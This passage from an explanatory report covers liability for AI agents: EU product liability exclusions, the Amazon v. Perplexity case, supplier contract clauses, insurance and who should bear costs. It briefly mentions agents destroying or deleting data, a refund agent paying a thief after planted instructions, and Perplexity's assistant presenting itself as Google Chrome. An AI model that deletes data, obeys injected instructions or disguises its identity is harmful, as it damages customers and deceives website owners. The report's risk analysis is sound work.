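If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. A complete log of the agent's actions is therefore valuable to both the manufacturer and the claimant.

Only individuals can bring a claim, although an insurer that has paid one can take over the claim. Several kinds of loss are outside the directive:

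| Loss | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The refund agent wrongly refuses €40 | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The recruitment agent rejects someone because of a disability | No, discrimination alone does not count |
| An agent reveals a customer's address | No, a breach of privacy alone does not count |
| Faulty code in a photo-storage app destroys a family's pictures | Yes, unless the family can restore them free of charge |
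| The same fault destroys a rental firm's booking records | No, the firm is not an individual and the data is professional |
| An agent that controls a home heating system causes a fire | Yes, for injuries and private property |

The directive therefore does little for the people whom the refund and recruitment agents are most likely to harm. It matters more to the software company, which is the manufacturer of any app it sells, even if its coding agent wrote the faulty code. A deployer that only rents an agent is normally not liable, but it can become liable if it substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, much as it can become a provider under the AI Act.

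In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for many of the excluded losses. It would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims for discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Those claims now depend on existing EU rules, such as the GDPR's right to compensation, and on each country's own law.

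### Amazon v. Perplexity

Agents also shop, book and search on websites whose owners may not want them. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity refused to make its agent act openly, which Amazon's terms require. Amazon sued in November under the federal anti-hacking law (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and its Californian equivalent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts.

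The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The outcome depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

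The court limited its ruling to these laws and facts and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that an agent carries more risk if its provider's servers contact the website directly.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. A software industry group supported the request, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according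 to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It had blocked Meta's Muse from its store the evening before. No decision on the new complaint appears to have followed by early December.

The ruling protects the company that makes an agent more than the organisation that uses it. If the organisation is considered the visitor to a website, it has also agreed to the website's terms. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent logs in to a wholesaler's website that forbids automated access. The wholesaler might struggle to prove much financial loss, but it could close the shop's account a week before Christmas. The shop should check the terms of the sites its agent uses and have the agent identify itself.

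### What supplier contracts shift

A contract between the shop and its supplier cannot take away a customer's claim, but it can determine which of the two companies ultimately pays. Suppliers usually write the first draft. Three kinds of clause matter most.

**Liability caps.** Many software contracts limit what the supplier owes to the fees for the previous 12 months. If the shop pays €3,000 a month, the cap is €36,000. The shop would then bear at least €264,000 of a €300,000 loss from a leak, even if the supplier was entirely at fault. Contracts also often exclude indirect losses, such as lost sales. The shop should ask for a higher cap for data breaches and wrong payments, and for the contract to define money the agent wrongly pays out as a direct loss.

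**Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of a claim against someone else. Suppliers commonly offer one for copyright claims, which are not the main danger for any of the three deployments. The employer needs one for discrimination claims that result from the supplier's ranking method. The supplier will reasonably refuse to cover claims that result from criteria the employer added, so the contract should record who chose each criterion. An indemnity is worth no more than the supplier can pay, and a start-up facing the same claim from 200 customers may become insolvent before it has paid them all.

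**Notice of model changes.** The supplier should give written notice, for example 30 days, before it changes the model, the built-in instructions or the tools. Notice is of little use unless the shop can also test the new version, stay on the old one for a while, and leave without penalty if the new one fails. Suppliers need an exception for urgent security repairs, but they should tell customers about those on the same day.

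The supplier's own contract with the model developer probably also caps liability. A supplier that promises the shop €1 million but can recover only €50,000 from the developer must pay the difference itself, so the shop should ask whether the supplier has insurance to back its promise.

### What insurance covers

Insurers wrote most existing business policies without AI agents in mind. A policy that does not mention AI may cover an agent's mistake, but the organisation might only learn whether it is covered after making a claim.

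| Loss | Policy to check first | Question for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions make the refund agent pay a thief | Crime or cyber | Does the policy pay if the thief deceived software and not an employee? |
| The recruitment agent rejects disabled applicants | Employment practices liability | Does it cover claims by applicants and decisions that software made? |
| The coding agent deletes customers' data | Technology errors and omissions | Does it cover work that no employee reviewed? |
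| The coding agent deletes the company's own data | Cyber | Does it pay when no outsider broke in? |

Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. An insurer could use wording that broad to dispute a claim because an employee had used an agent to draft one email. At each renewal, an organisation should therefore check the exclusions against its register of agents.

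Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy from insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. The buyer needs a reliable measurement of the original accuracy, so a company that never tested its agent would have trouble getting this cover or claiming on it.

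The shop should also compare each policy with its own controls. If its daily cap limits a mass refund to €20,000, a policy with a €50,000 deductible would pay nothing towards that loss. The shop would do better to spend the premium on cover for customers' claims after a data leak, which the refund cap doesn't limit.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. For AI agents, the cheapest precautions are sometimes available to the deployer and sometimes to the developer.

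The deployer is better placed to prevent harm that depends on its own business. The shop can set its daily cap on refunds in a few minutes, but the supplier does not know how much the shop normally refunds or can afford to lose. The shop would also have less reason to keep the cap if the supplier had to pay for every loss.

The developer is better placed to fix a weakness that affects many customers. Suppose 1,000 shops rent the same agent and each expects to lose €2,000 a year to planted instructions. A €300,000 improvement that halves those losses would save the shops €1 million a year together. No single shop would pay €300,000 to save €1,000 a year, and most could not change the model. The developer could raise its prices to pay for the work, but shops that can't compare the security of different agents may choose the cheapest.

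Discrimination in hiring is often the second kind of harm. One employer may have too few disabled applicants to measure how its agent treats them, but a supplier with 1,000 customers may be able to combine their results. This is a good reason to allow claims like Mobley's against suppliers. The employer should still bear some liability, because it chooses the job criteria and decides whether a recruiter reads the applications.

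It is fairer to let the victim claim from the deployer, which chose to use the agent and is easy to find, than to make the victim identify the cheapest precaution. The latter would be unworkable, since a rejected job applicant cannot know whether the fault was in the model, the tools or the employer's criteria. The deployer should then be able to recover from the supplier the cost of any fault that only the supplier could have prevented. In practice, it often can't. A large employer can negotiate for this right, but a small shop usually has to accept standard terms. If those terms make the shop responsible for everything the agent does, the supplier has little financial reason to pay for the €300,000 improvement.
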